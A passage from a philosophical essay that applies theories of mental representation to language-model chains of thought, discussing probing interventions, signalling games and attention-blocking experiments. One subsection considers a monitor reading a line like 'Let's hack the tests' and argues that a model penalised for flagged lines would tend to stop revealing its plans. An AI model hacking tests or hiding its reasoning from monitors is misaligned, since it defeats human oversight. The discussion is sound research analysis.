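Harding develops similar ideas into a test for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The test has three criteria: Information, Use and Misrepresentation. Harding offers them as building blocks for different theories, not as a complete definition.

Let $s$ be an input, $h(s)$ the activation it produces, and $Z$ the property in question, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. To test for Information, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier $g_Z$ that takes in an activation and gives a probability for each possible value of $Z$. A probe that does well on new inputs shows that the activations and the property share information:

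$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $I(Z;h)$ is how much the uncertainty about $Z$ falls once the activation is known.

To test for Use, researchers apply an intervention $a$ that makes the activation less informative about $Z$, and see whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this the ablate condition:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

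Nobody knows exactly how the network's later layers extract the information, so the inequality must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

The intervention must also leave other information alone. In Harding's example, the language model BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. An intervention meant to remove information about singular and plural might also scramble the model's analysis of the sentence, and a worse answer would then prove little. So for every other property $Y$, the control condition requires:

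$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In practice, researchers can control only for the properties they think of, and only approximately.

The modify condition is for interventions that move the activation towards a chosen set of probabilities $q_Z(s)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

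A correct intervention is one where $q_Z(s)$ is the truth, still with everything else held constant. If it improves the output, the original activation misrepresented the property. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. If moving the activation towards "noun" makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports the researcher's suspicion.

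All these definitions are for activations. We can extend them to written steps by putting the number after the equals sign in place of the activation and the partial product in place of $Z$:

| Intervention | Change to the text | Evidence that it would give |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | "17 × 20 = 340" becomes "17 × 20 is between 300 and 400" | Use, if answers get worse |
| Modify | "17 × 20 = 340" becomes "17 × 20 = 350" | Use of the value, if the answer becomes 418 |
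| Correct | A mistaken "17 × 20 = 360" becomes "17 × 20 = 340" | Misrepresentation, if 428 becomes 408 |

The original line leaves no uncertainty about the stated product, so the product's entropy is 0. The vaguer line leaves 101 possible whole numbers, and if they are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. That satisfies the ablate condition, at least for someone who reads the line in the ordinary way. Ordinary reading replaces the probe here, and we need separate evidence to tell whether it is a good stand-in for the network's own processing.

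In these terms, the number shifts used to compute the True-Thinking Score are modify interventions. Deleting a step is closer to ablation but violates the control condition. Changing one number in an equation also partly violates it. Experimenters could reduce that problem by having the model write "First part: 340" instead, which contains no factors for the new value to contradict.

The correct intervention also distinguishes two kinds of false line. When the model writes 360 and answers 428, correcting the line should fix the answer. In the triangle problem, the answer is already right, so correcting the unused hypotenuse of 16 can't improve it. By Harding's definition, that line didn't misrepresent anything, even though it is false.

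Harding stipulates the task, as Williams points out, whereas Shea would derive it from the system's history. Stipulating the task makes the experiments easier to run because researchers don't have to reconstruct the training. But researchers who stipulate different tasks can disagree about which outputs are failures, and so about which activations misrepresent.

### Whether the order of steps can carry content

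Shea holds that structural correspondence, as well as correlation, can give content. In a structural correspondence, relations among vehicles match relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Such matches are far too easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on a London parade ground match the towns and rivers of India under some mapping. A match can therefore give content only if the system's processing responds systematically to the relation among the vehicles, the relation in the world matters to the system's tasks, and the match helps directly to explain how the system performs them.

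Place cells in the rat hippocampus are the best-known example. Each cell fires at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other. When the rat plans a route, it appears to run through sequences of these cells and choose a short one. Activation between two cells then represents that their locations are close together. In contrast, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, but respond to each call separately. Even if we could order the calls acoustically to match how high up the predators are, the ordering would represent nothing because the monkeys don't use it.

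A chain of thought can contain the kind of structure that Shea describes. Suppose a model is asked who came second in a race and writes "Ana, Ben, Caro" before answering. If someone swaps the last two names and the model answers "Caro", and its answers follow the list in the same way for any names and positions, the model is using the order of the list to stand for the finishing order.

By contrast, in the three lines leading to 408, the model could do the two multiplications in either order, so their order doesn't explain its success. The third line does depend on the other two, much as 408 depends on 340 and 68, but Shea argues that a computational step isn't itself a structural representation. His example is a simplified account of depth perception, in which the brain works out an object's distance from the difference between signals for the directions of the two eyes. That difference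 represents the object's distance, not a relation between the eyes. Likewise, the sum in the third line represents a new quantity, not the fact that one number depends on another.

Dependence between lines could carry content if the model used it as such. If the model found a mistake in 340, redid 408 but left 68 alone, and handled other chains the same way, its behaviour would be sensitive to which lines depend on which. That sensitivity would help explain how it recovers from errors.

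Williams discusses structural correspondences inside language models and asks of each whether the network's processing responds to the internal relation and whether the match with the world contributes to success. On the first question, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding a vector taken from a question about Poland's capital to the activations could change the names of other countries to those of their capitals, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. On the second, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and two models got worse at naming the country.

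Williams doesn't think the coordinate experiment settles the matter. Both models had only pre-training, so their success should depend on how probable their answers were, not on whether the answers were true. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival explanation that the models rely on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes adjusting each correspondence separately and comparing the effects, using cases where the correspondences probably differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

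This comparison would be easy to run on a written list. If a model lists cities by population before answering a question about their sizes, experimenters could reorder the list by true population or by how often people mention each city, and compare the accuracy of the model's answers under each order.

### Objections to using the theory this way

Shea didn't develop the theory for sentences. The 2018 book deliberately excludes representations whose content depends on consciousness, on justifying beliefs for a person, on giving reasons to other people, or on a structure like that of natural language. *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea 2024) describes reasoning as a series of steps between thoughts with sentence-like structure, but Shea still considers it too early to give a theory of content for conceptual thought. Shea also accepts that a written sentence can mean what its writer intends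 without needing a task function.

So a defender of the extension has to argue that some written steps work like the simpler states in Shea's examples. This is plausible for "340", which varies from problem to problem much as the charging machine's registers vary with position, but much less so for "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". If models write lines like this more often after a mistake, the lines carry only the information that something has gone wrong, which is much less than they mean to a reader.

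The same vehicle may also fit several contents. In a problem about 17 rows of 24 chairs, "340" could represent a number or a quantity of chairs. Shea considers a similar case in the brain, where one register seems to track the number of items, whether tones or objects, while something else tracks their kind. Because the same register works for every kind, Shea concludes that it represents number in general. By the same reasoning, if a model adds 340 and 68 in the same way for chairs, euros and bare numbers, "340" would represent a number, and the word "chairs" would specify what is being counted.

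The first partial product also correlates with the final answer, since a larger partial product usually means a larger total. Shea's test may not show which of the two the step represents, because a closer match with either could improve performance. The test also gives no clear result for ALCOVE, an artificial network whose middle layer could represent individual objects or the categories they belong to. Shea concludes that the layer represents individual objects, because giving each stage its own job better explains how the network sorts them. On that principle, 340 represents the partial product, and only the last line represents the total. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy will remain, and Harding accepts it for properties that no intervention can separate.

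Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, argues that Shea can't coherently combine a system's history with its present organisation. To describe the number register's task as reporting the number of items, Sánchez says, Shea must already know what the register represents, so the history of learning contributes nothing to the content. Sánchez also sees a dilemma in the requirement that behaviour be robust. If every behaviour that selection has favoured counts as robust, the requirement adds nothing. If a system needs at least two ways of tracking the same thing, as a plant has when it detects evening by both temperature and light, then its present organisation seems to determine whether its behaviour is robust, without any history. Shea replies, as Sánchez reports, that robustness comes in degrees and is distinct from a history of selection or learning, though laws of nature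 link the two. Sánchez finds this unconvincing because such a link doesn't make the history part of what determines whether behaviour is robust.

For language models, history seems to contribute more than Sánchez allows. Two models could write "Warsaw" by similar internal means after Poland's imaginary change of capital, and we could tell only from their training that one had failed and the other hadn't. Oddly, relying on history also implies that the lines written by a network whose weights came together by chance would at first represent nothing, even if it wrote the same lines and reached the same answers as a trained model. Shea accepts the equivalent result for a chance duplicate of an animal, on the grounds that nothing yet makes some of its behaviour a success and some a failure.

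Rupert (2021) rejects the focus on success altogether in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to Shea with the same title as Shea's book. Rupert argues that cognitive science explains patterns of behaviour, many of which are neither successes nor failures. For example, after a subliminal glimpse of "stamp", people are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Cognitive scientists also appeal to representations to explain delusions, although it makes little sense to call a delusion a success or a failure at some task.

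Rupert considers two defences. Shea could limit the theory to computations that have definite right and wrong outputs, though Rupert suspects that human brains are too messy for this to help much. Multiplication in a trained model fits this defence much better, since every product has a correct value and training can reward correct answers. Shea could instead say that a state gets its content from successful cases and keeps it in abnormal ones. Rupert doubts this will work, because Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and it may process them differently in abnormal cases. When a model copies a planted 32 into its answer about the triangle's perimeter, researchers can check for such a difference directly by comparing how the network processes the planted number with how it processes totals it worked out itself.

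## The view that content depends on what reads the step

A honeybee that has found nectar flies home and dances on the comb. The angle of its run to the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, and the run is longer when the flowers are farther away. Other bees follow the dance and then fly to the flowers. Ruth Millikan treats the dance as a representation and holds that we find out what it represents by looking at the bees that follow it.

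The theory requires a producer and a consumer that evolution, or a similar process, has shaped to cooperate. Dancing is useful only if other bees respond by flying to the flowers, and following a dance is useful only if dances match where the nectar is. The consumer's response then determines the content. When a dance sends bees one kilometre, 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the flight brings in food if there is nectar at that spot. Successes like this explain why bees still respond to dances as they do, so the dance represents that there is nectar there. If a storm has since stripped the flowers, the dance is false. The same rule gives content to a dance at an angle that no bee has danced before.

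In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau explains the meaning of vervet monkeys' alarm calls by how the monkeys respond to them. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm, and each call is true in the circumstance where its response helps them survive. A call doesn't have to be true most of the time to mean "snake". Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that it can have this meaning even if snakes are rare and many of the calls are false alarms.

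Applying the theory to chains of thought extends it. The obvious consumer of "17 × 20 = 340" is the later computation that takes the number and adds 68. This computation gives the right answer only if the number is the product of 17 and 20, so the line represents the number as that product. If the model writes 360 instead, the line is false by the same rule, and the answer 428 is wrong because the consumer used the false line.

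### Senders and receivers

The philosopher David Lewis described a simple model of such cooperation in 1969. A sender can observe the state of the world but can only produce signals, while a receiver can observe only the signals but can act. In Lewis's example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs up one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the defence accordingly. Each side follows a rule:

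$$f_S: \text{states} \to \text{signals}, \qquad f_R: \text{signals} \to \text{acts}$$

Together, the rules match acts to states, and neither side can do better by changing its own rule alone. Lewis assumed that both sides were rational. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can establish the same arrangement among organisms with little or no psychology. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains that reinforcement learning can also establish it, which makes the model relevant to neural networks.

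Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content in these systems. The informational content of a signal $M$ is the list of probabilities $P(S_i \mid M)$ for the possible states. Its functional content depends on which states have helped to keep the signalling going. To calculate it, they first find the baseline, which is the best average payoff available if the receiver ignores all signals. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which the response to $M$ beats the baseline in state $S_i$. If the sender and receiver gain different amounts, $g_i$ is the smaller one, and if either fails to beat the baseline, it is zero. When the receiver always responds to $M$ with the same act, the weight of each state is

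$$F_i(M) = \frac{P(S_i \mid M)\, g_i}{\sum_j P(S_j \mid M)\, g_j}$$

One of their cases has three equally likely states but only two signals, so the sender uses one signal for both $S_1$ and $S_2$. The receiver's response earns 7 in $S_1$ and 4 in $S_2$, and the baseline is 4. The signal's informational content is divided equally between the two states, but its functional content is $S_1$ alone, because the response earns no more than the baseline in $S_2$.

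Informational and functional content treat error differently. Suppose that when a model writes 340 as its first partial product, the true product is 340 in 90% of cases and some other number in 10%. The informational content includes both possibilities, so it gives no reason to call the line false in that 10%. (Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, finds that Skyrms's purely informational account also has trouble with misrepresentation.) But if the model gets the answer right only when the product is 340, the functional content is that the product is 340, and the line is false whenever it isn't.

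A signal has functional content only if the receiver responds to it differently from at least one other signal. If a model ignored whatever number was in this position in all problems of this kind, the number would have no functional content for the model.

Studying these two rules also requires different experiments. Comparing the numbers a model writes with the true products reveals the sender's rule. Changing 340 to 350 and observing the answer reveals the receiver's rule. The experimenter has replaced the sender in that second test, so edits alone can't show that the two rules match.

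### A message to a later pass

The sender and receiver can be the same individual at different times. In *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith describes memory as sending messages over time. The clearest cases are diaries and the tape of a Turing machine, where something writes marks and later reads them. In the brain's own memory, according to mainstream neuroscience, experience instead leaves traces that affect later behaviour without anything reading them. A chain of thought is closer to the diary, because earlier forward passes write it and later ones read it.

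The same network writes and reads the step, which isn't a problem in itself. Vervet monkeys both give alarm calls and respond to them, and in some of the evolutionary models that Shea and colleagues discuss, each agent sends half the time and receives the other half.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith hold that a sender and receiver can be more or less distinct, and they warn that a receiver isn't simply everything that happens after a signal. Neurons do much more than pass signals along, so it is often hard to say where a signal ends and its user begins. The activations inside a forward pass seem to raise the same difficulty. A written token has a clearer boundary because it stays the same until a later pass reads it.

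A chain of thought also differs from Lewis's model in a more serious way. Revere couldn't see the British from where he was, but a later pass has the whole question as input and might be able to work out 17 × 20 again. The earlier pass supplies only the result of a computation already done. That result is useful to a model that needs several passes to solve the problem, because the later pass can start from 340 in its first layer. A model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do such arithmetic in one pass, may gain nothing from the written line. Its passes would then hardly form a sender-receiver system, even if it wrote the same text.

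### What a consumer must be able to do

Having a producer and a consumer may not be enough to make something a representation. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the example of a flintlock pistol. Pulling the trigger makes a spark, and the spark sets off the powder, so the spark has a producer and a consumer. But saying that the spark represents the trigger pull to the powder explains nothing more about the pistol. The hormone vasopressin is a biological example. The brain releases it when the blood is too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys retain more water. Calling the hormone a representation adds little or nothing to this explanation.

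Butlin proposes that the consumer should be active, but it is hard to say what this means. It isn't enough that the consumer can respond to the same signal in more than one way. A chemical makes silk trees fold their leaves at night, and if the trees also made a second chemical that blocked the first, the leaves would sometimes fold and sometimes stay open without being any more active. It also isn't enough that something else can cause the same response, because a second hormone with the same effect as vasopressin wouldn't make the kidneys active.

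Butlin therefore looks at the mechanisms inside the consumer. The smallest mechanism whose function is to respond to the representation must be separate from the smallest mechanism that generates the resulting behaviour, so that neither is part of the other. Ants of some species rush towards the source of an alarm chemical. Their motor system also moves them for many other purposes, so it is separate from the mechanism that detects the chemical and triggers the rush. In the kidneys, by contrast, the mechanism that responds to vasopressin is probably part of the one that retains water. Because the ant's mechanisms are separate, we can explain how it runs without mentioning the alarm, and then use the alarm's content to explain why it runs at the right time. Butlin suggests that this condition may be sufficient for representation when there is also a producer and a consumer, but doesn't claim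 that it is necessary.

A language model plausibly meets the condition if the behaviour in our example is writing "408". It can also write 408 as a page number or a telephone area code, so the mechanism that writes the digits is presumably separate from the one that picks up 340 and adds 68. If the behaviour is the addition, the two mechanisms may be the same. Butlin finds the same ambiguity in the brain, where signals for the value of an outcome clearly meet the condition only if the behaviour is the whole person's action rather than the next calculation. The counting tokens that helped Astra seem more like the spark, since there is no evidence that anything in the network registers a particular number among them and adjusts the answer to fit.

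### Pre-training, reward and talking to oneself

Millikan's theory also requires a history that shaped the producer and the consumer to fit each other. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on Shea to argue that learning and design can supply functions, so it doesn't matter that language models never evolved. But the learning has to produce this mutual fit, and the two main stages of training differ in whether they do.

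In pre-training on human text, a network learns to write lines like "17 × 20 = 340" and to continue sensibly from them. But it never has to rely on a line it wrote itself, so its success in using such lines can't directly improve how it writes them. Godfrey-Smith uses the biologists' term "cue" for a sign whose production doesn't depend on feedback from its use, such as a cloud that someone takes as a sign of rain. A pre-trained model's own steps resemble cues in this respect, although they follow conventions that people developed to communicate.

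Rewarding right answers provides the missing feedback. The model writes a chain of thought, continues from it and answers, and a reward makes the whole sequence more likely. If a way of writing partial products helps later passes, training can reinforce the writing and the reading together. The theory requires this mutual adaptation, but reward produces it only for the kinds of line that helped.

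A similar question arises about young children who talk to themselves. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes how the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky disagreed about this speech. Piaget thought it was an immature attempt at conversation that would die out. Vygotsky thought it helped children solve problems and later became silent inner speech. Buckner gives the example of rhymes about rabbit ears that help children remember how to tie their shoes. In Millikan's terms, the speech has a consumer in the child only on Vygotsky's view. Children also learn to talk from other people before they use speech to guide themselves, much as a model learns from human text before reward trains it to use its own text.

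### Other readers of the same line

A reasoning step can have other consumers besides the network. A person may read it, a monitor may check it for misconduct, and a program may search the text for the final answer and pass it on for grading. If content depends on the consumer, the same line can have a different content for each of them, or none. Here are three lines from different chains of thought, with the content each would plausibly have:

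| Line | Later passes | Person | Monitor | Answer-extracting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340" | The partial product is 340 | The partial product is 340 | None | None |
| "Let's hack the tests" | A direction to exploit the tests | The model intends to cheat | The model is about to cheat | None |
| "Final answer: 428" | None, if the text ends there | 17 × 24 is 428 | None | The model's submitted answer is 428 |

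The last line is false for the person but true for the program, which is used only to determine what the model submitted. The monitor treats 340 and 360 the same way, so neither number has functional content for it.

The reasoning step "Let's hack the tests" directs the model's later passes but informs the monitor. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report Lewis's suggestion that a signal informs if the receiver has more freedom in how to respond than the sender has in what to signal, and directs if the sender has more freedom. The same words can do both if they largely settle what the model does next but leave the monitor's operators many possible responses.

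The monitor also differs from the later passes because developers usually haven't trained the model to write for it. The lines are cues for the monitor, like tree rings for a forester. If developers penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged a line, the writing would start to adapt to the monitor, but the model's interests would conflict with the monitor's. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state signalling games, which found that informative signalling was more likely to be able to last the more the two sides agreed about which acts were best. A few games allowed it even when they disagreed completely. A model that loses reward by revealing its plans would tend to stop revealing them.

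Planer and Godfrey-Smith don't think we have to choose one of these contents as the real one. Once we know what the sender and receiver do with a signal, and why they do it, there is nothing more to learn about its meaning. They also suspect people are too quick to see signs because they are so used to words and maps. This is a risk with any text in plain English.

### Which sentences the later text draws on

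To apply this view to a real chain of thought, researchers have to find out which steps later passes read. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried three methods in *Thought Anchors*, using R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer model. They chose ten difficult MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. Another language model sorted the sentences into eight types, including calculations (about a third), recalled facts, plans, and expressions of doubt.

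Their first method was resampling, with 100 continuations from just after a given sentence and 100 from just before it. From the second set they kept only runs in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning. If $A$ is the answer with the original sentence $S$ in place, and $A'$ is the answer after a replacement $T$, the sentence's importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \,\|\, p(A)\big)$$

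Plans and doubts had more influence than calculations and recalled facts. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the most influence. A plan often has no effect on an immediate answer because the model hasn't carried it out yet.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied the number's five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is only three digits in binary (110). The fourteenth sentence of its reasoning proposed converting the number to decimal first. This sharply raised the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer, 19, though the model would still have been wrong if it had answered immediately after that sentence.

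The second method used attention. Attention heads are the components of the network that draw on earlier positions. Some of them concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and very little to calculations. But the researchers left out sentences fewer than four apart because they wanted to study distant connections. A model usually uses a line like "17 × 20 = 340" within the next line or two, so we can learn little about such steps from this result.

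When the researchers disabled the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, its accuracy fell from 64% to 28%. It fell to 37% when they instead disabled 512 heads that were mostly other heads chosen at random from the same layers. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only about four points when they disabled 256 heads. So receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others.

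The third method most directly tests what later passes read. The researchers left a sentence in the text but blocked every later token from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for each later token changed, and averaged the changes over each later sentence. This measures a direct effect, because the sentences in between are unchanged and can still carry information from the blocked one.

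In the base-16 problem, blocking the sentence where the model decided to check its answer of 20 particularly affected the later sentences where it noted that the new method gave 19 and where it attributed the mismatch to leading zeros. Blocking the line where it first reached 419,430, the number's decimal value, affected the sentences where it decided to check its work and where it concluded, "That seems correct."

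Across the 20 chains, the results of blocking agreed only modestly with those of resampling. The correlation was positive in 19 chains but averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects. The correlation supports the idea that later text draws on some sentences much more than others, but it is too weak for one method to replace the other. The researchers repeated the resampling and most of the attention analysis on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with similar results, but didn't repeat the blocking.

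The model's training also complicates the link to Millikan. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to imitate chains of thought from the larger R1, which had learned from reward. The smaller model copied a way of writing that had proved useful to another network, so its writing and reading didn't adapt to each other through reward. A defender of Millikan could compare this to a child learning words whose use other people have already established. There is some evidence that the imitation changed how the model reads. The sentences that its receiver heads attended to most got 1.8 times as much attention as the corresponding sentences in the original Qwen model, but the researchers found no such difference for Llama.

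### Attention without uptake

A critic can object that attending to a sentence isn't the same as using its content, since a head can attend to "419,430" without the number affecting anything that follows. Blocking that attention does change the later text, but like deletion, it removes the wording along with the value. It also puts the network in a situation unlike any in its training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, and the later text might change for that reason alone.

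Other evidence suggests that a model can make little use of reasoning it is given. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether prompts showed models the final answer. The models' performance depended mainly on seeing the answer, and they were poor at deducing it from the reasoning alone. The tests used only one dataset, and because they supplied the reasoning in the prompt, they don't show how a model treats steps it has written itself. Zhao and colleagues did examine a model's own steps. When they changed the activations but not the words, a decorative check began to affect the answer, so a step's presence in the text doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

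Someone who holds a consumer-based theory can accept all this. On Millikan's view, attention is at most part of how the consumer works, and the consumer's response must depend on the content in a way that has led to success. Researchers can use attention to decide where to look for such a response. In the base-16 problem, they could change 419,430 to 419,450 throughout the first calculation and rerun the model's check. If the model then reported a mismatch, and did so reliably with other numbers, it would be comparing the two values. If it still wrote "That seems correct", the check would not have used the earlier number, however much attention that number received.

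## The view that content is a convenient description

Suppose researchers traced every step from a model's writing "17 × 20 = 340" to its answer, 408. They could describe all of it as tokens and activations causing further tokens and activations, without mentioning the product of 17 and 20. If that description were complete, calling the line a representation would seem to add nothing to it.

In *Demands on a representational theory*, William Ramsey (2007) raises this worry about cognitive science in general. He compares representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the spheres explained how the stars kept their positions while they circled the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns, nobody needed the spheres for that, but he and others kept them. Ramsey thinks something similar happened when cognitive scientists moved from models that process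 symbols to neural networks and kept calling the networks' internal states representations.

### What a representation has to do

Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain, in causal or mechanical terms, what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. The state must have content, and that content must be relevant to how the system uses the state. Ramsey imagines a biologist who calls some structure a pump but can explain only that it absorbs a chemical, which makes it sound more like a sponge.

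Some definitions of representation are so loose that almost anything meets them. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that digestion takes in a cold beer and then depends on what the drinker has eaten, but the beer doesn't designate the meal. Tokens in a counting sequence raise the same problem. What a network computes at a "7" depends on the question that came before it, so by Newell's definition the 7 would designate the question.

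Ramsey also doubts that representations include receptors, which are states that respond reliably to some condition. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, repeats Ramsey's example of the immune system, which responds reliably to infections although nobody would say its job is to represent them. Ramsey sees a receptor as only a causal relay that is triggered by one thing and triggers another.

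The line "17 × 20 = 340" might be a relay too. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* suggests a way to investigate this, which is to change the information a state carries without changing its causal role. Experimenters could take 1,000 multiplication problems in which a model has written a line like "First part: 340", shuffle these lines among the problems, and let the model finish. A model that relies on the line would still add the second partial product to whatever number was there, but nearly all of its answers would be wrong. By contrast, shuffling the sparks among flintlock pistols would make no difference, since any spark can fire any pistol.

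This result might not satisfy Ramsey. Houses would also get too hot or too cold if someone shuffled the readings of their thermostats, and Ramsey would presumably count a thermostat's sensor as another receptor. So the shuffle can show that a model relies on the information in its lines, but we would still have to decide whether that is enough for representation.

Ward asks a similar question about states that direct behaviour. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is a trigger, and it would be odd to say it represents the command to contract. Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours. "Let me check this another way" would meet this condition if it sometimes led the model to divide 408 by 24 and sometimes to work out 17 × 25 − 17. If the line only ever made the model write the same formula next, it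 would be a trigger.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues don't look for a single job description. They sort the ways in which researchers use the word "representation" into three levels, which we can apply to the written line:

| Level | What makes a state a representation | When "17 × 20 = 340" qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something else | The number in this position varies with the true product |
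| 2. Usability | It bears on a goal, or has a format that the system could process | The number matters for the answer, or later passes could add it to 68 |
| 3. Use | It has a causal effect on behaviour or on other parts of the system | Changing the number changes the answer |

Level 1 gives no basis for calling a state wrong. Suppose a model always writes its first partial product 20 too high, giving 360 for 17 × 20. Its lines carry as much information as correct ones would, because anyone who knew the pattern could subtract 20. Baker and colleagues make the same point with prism glasses that flip a person's view. The wearer reaches to the wrong side, although the visual system carries as much information as before.

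At Level 2, the line with 360 can count as a misrepresentation because the goal is to multiply correctly. Whether a line is usable also depends on its format and on who reads it. In base 16, 340 is written 154, and a small model might be unable to add that to 68. Similarly, an encrypted file is usable only by someone who has the key.

Level 3 allows for misuse, in which the state is correct but the system uses it wrongly. If a model correctly writes 340 and 68 but then wrongly subtracts them to get 272, the error is in the subtraction, not in the written lines. But knowing what a state does doesn't settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls how it catches prey, but they still disagree about whether that part represents food or small moving objects.

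The levels serve different research, so the higher ones aren't better than the lower ones. For example, developers who train a small model on a larger model's chains of thought need steps that the small model can use, whether or not the larger model used them. Because so many notions are legitimate, Baker and colleagues see less point in asking which one is really representation. They accept that it is a factual question whether a system has the structure that a theory at one of these levels attributes to it.

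Rosa Cao, one of Baker's co-authors, gives use a central place in *Putting Representations to Use* (2022). *Representation in large language models* quotes Cao's expectation that changing a representation will change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". If someone edits 340 to 350 and the answer becomes 418, the change is of this kind. An answer of 9 would also result from the edit, but the content wouldn't help anyone understand it. Cao shares Ramsey's view that representations have a functional role, but Ward lists Cao among those who think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly.

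Cao allows the word "representation" more than one meaning. Cao's slides for the 2022 talk *What are representations for?* list several, including a person's own thoughts, patterns of activation that vary with something of interest, and anything that carries information for a user. In Middlebrooks's 2025 podcast discussion, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Cao is happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word for states that have little to do with mental representation. The mistake would be to switch between the two senses and claim an explanation that nobody has.

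Two other guests, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, had surveyed about 800 researchers and found that neuroscientists were very reluctant to say that brain activity *mis*represents anything. They concluded that neuroscientists don't distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which can't be false. People more easily make the opposite mistake with written steps. They can see that "17 × 20 = 360" is false, so they may assume it misrepresents something to the model.

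### Egan's gloss

In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan says that no special relation makes a state represent one thing and not another. She holds that a state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some purpose.

Egan's simplest example is a physical system that adds. A theorist describes it by mapping some of its states to the numbers being added and others to their sums. We can then say that the states represent those numbers, which Egan calls their mathematical contents. The mapping compactly describes the system's causal structure, and Egan sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent the numbers. If part of a network adds 340 and 68, we could describe that part in the same way.

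A full explanation also needs general facts about the environment, such as which conditions normally go with which internal states. For a perceptual system, these facts explain why computing a particular function lets an animal find the edge of an object. For our model, one such fact would be that it usually writes correct partial products. According to Egan, the causes and correlations together explain the success.

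Content is then a gloss, an informal description added to the causal explanation. It lets us sort a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, and it connects that explanation to the ability we wanted to explain, which we had described as "knowing where the object is" or, in our case, "multiplying correctly".

The best gloss depends on the purpose. Egan suggests that "fly" might suit someone studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" someone studying its survival, and "small dark moving thing" someone studying how the mechanism works. Likewise, in the problem about rows of chairs, a person planning the seating could read "340" as a number of chairs, while a researcher studying the model's arithmetic could read it as a bare number, and neither need be wrong.

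On this view, some glosses are still better than others. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. A gloss abbreviates facts about causes and correlations, and for some reasoning text there may be few such facts to abbreviate. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report evidence that the meaning and validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains. People could still read such text as an argument, but their reading wouldn't help explain the model's answers.

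A commenter on Egan's post objected that the gloss can't be optional, because theorists start from abilities already described in terms of content. Nobody could study how a model multiplies without first taking "408" to stand for a number. Egan replied that this affects only what is being explained, so it doesn't follow that the explanation must mention content too. That seems logically right, but it makes the gloss harder to do without than the word "gloss" suggests, since we need it to say what is being explained.

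### Shea's realist reply

Shea holds that the correlation that most directly explains a system's success determines the content. In his view, the content doesn't depend on who is asking, because explanations of this kind describe objective relations of dependence.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, agrees that the correlations are objective but thinks there are too many of them to single out one content. The frog's cells fire at flies, at small dark moving things and at nutritious flying objects. In Egan's view, Shea's choice of nutritious flying objects shows only that theorists like simple explanations, and their preferences can't determine what the cells represent.

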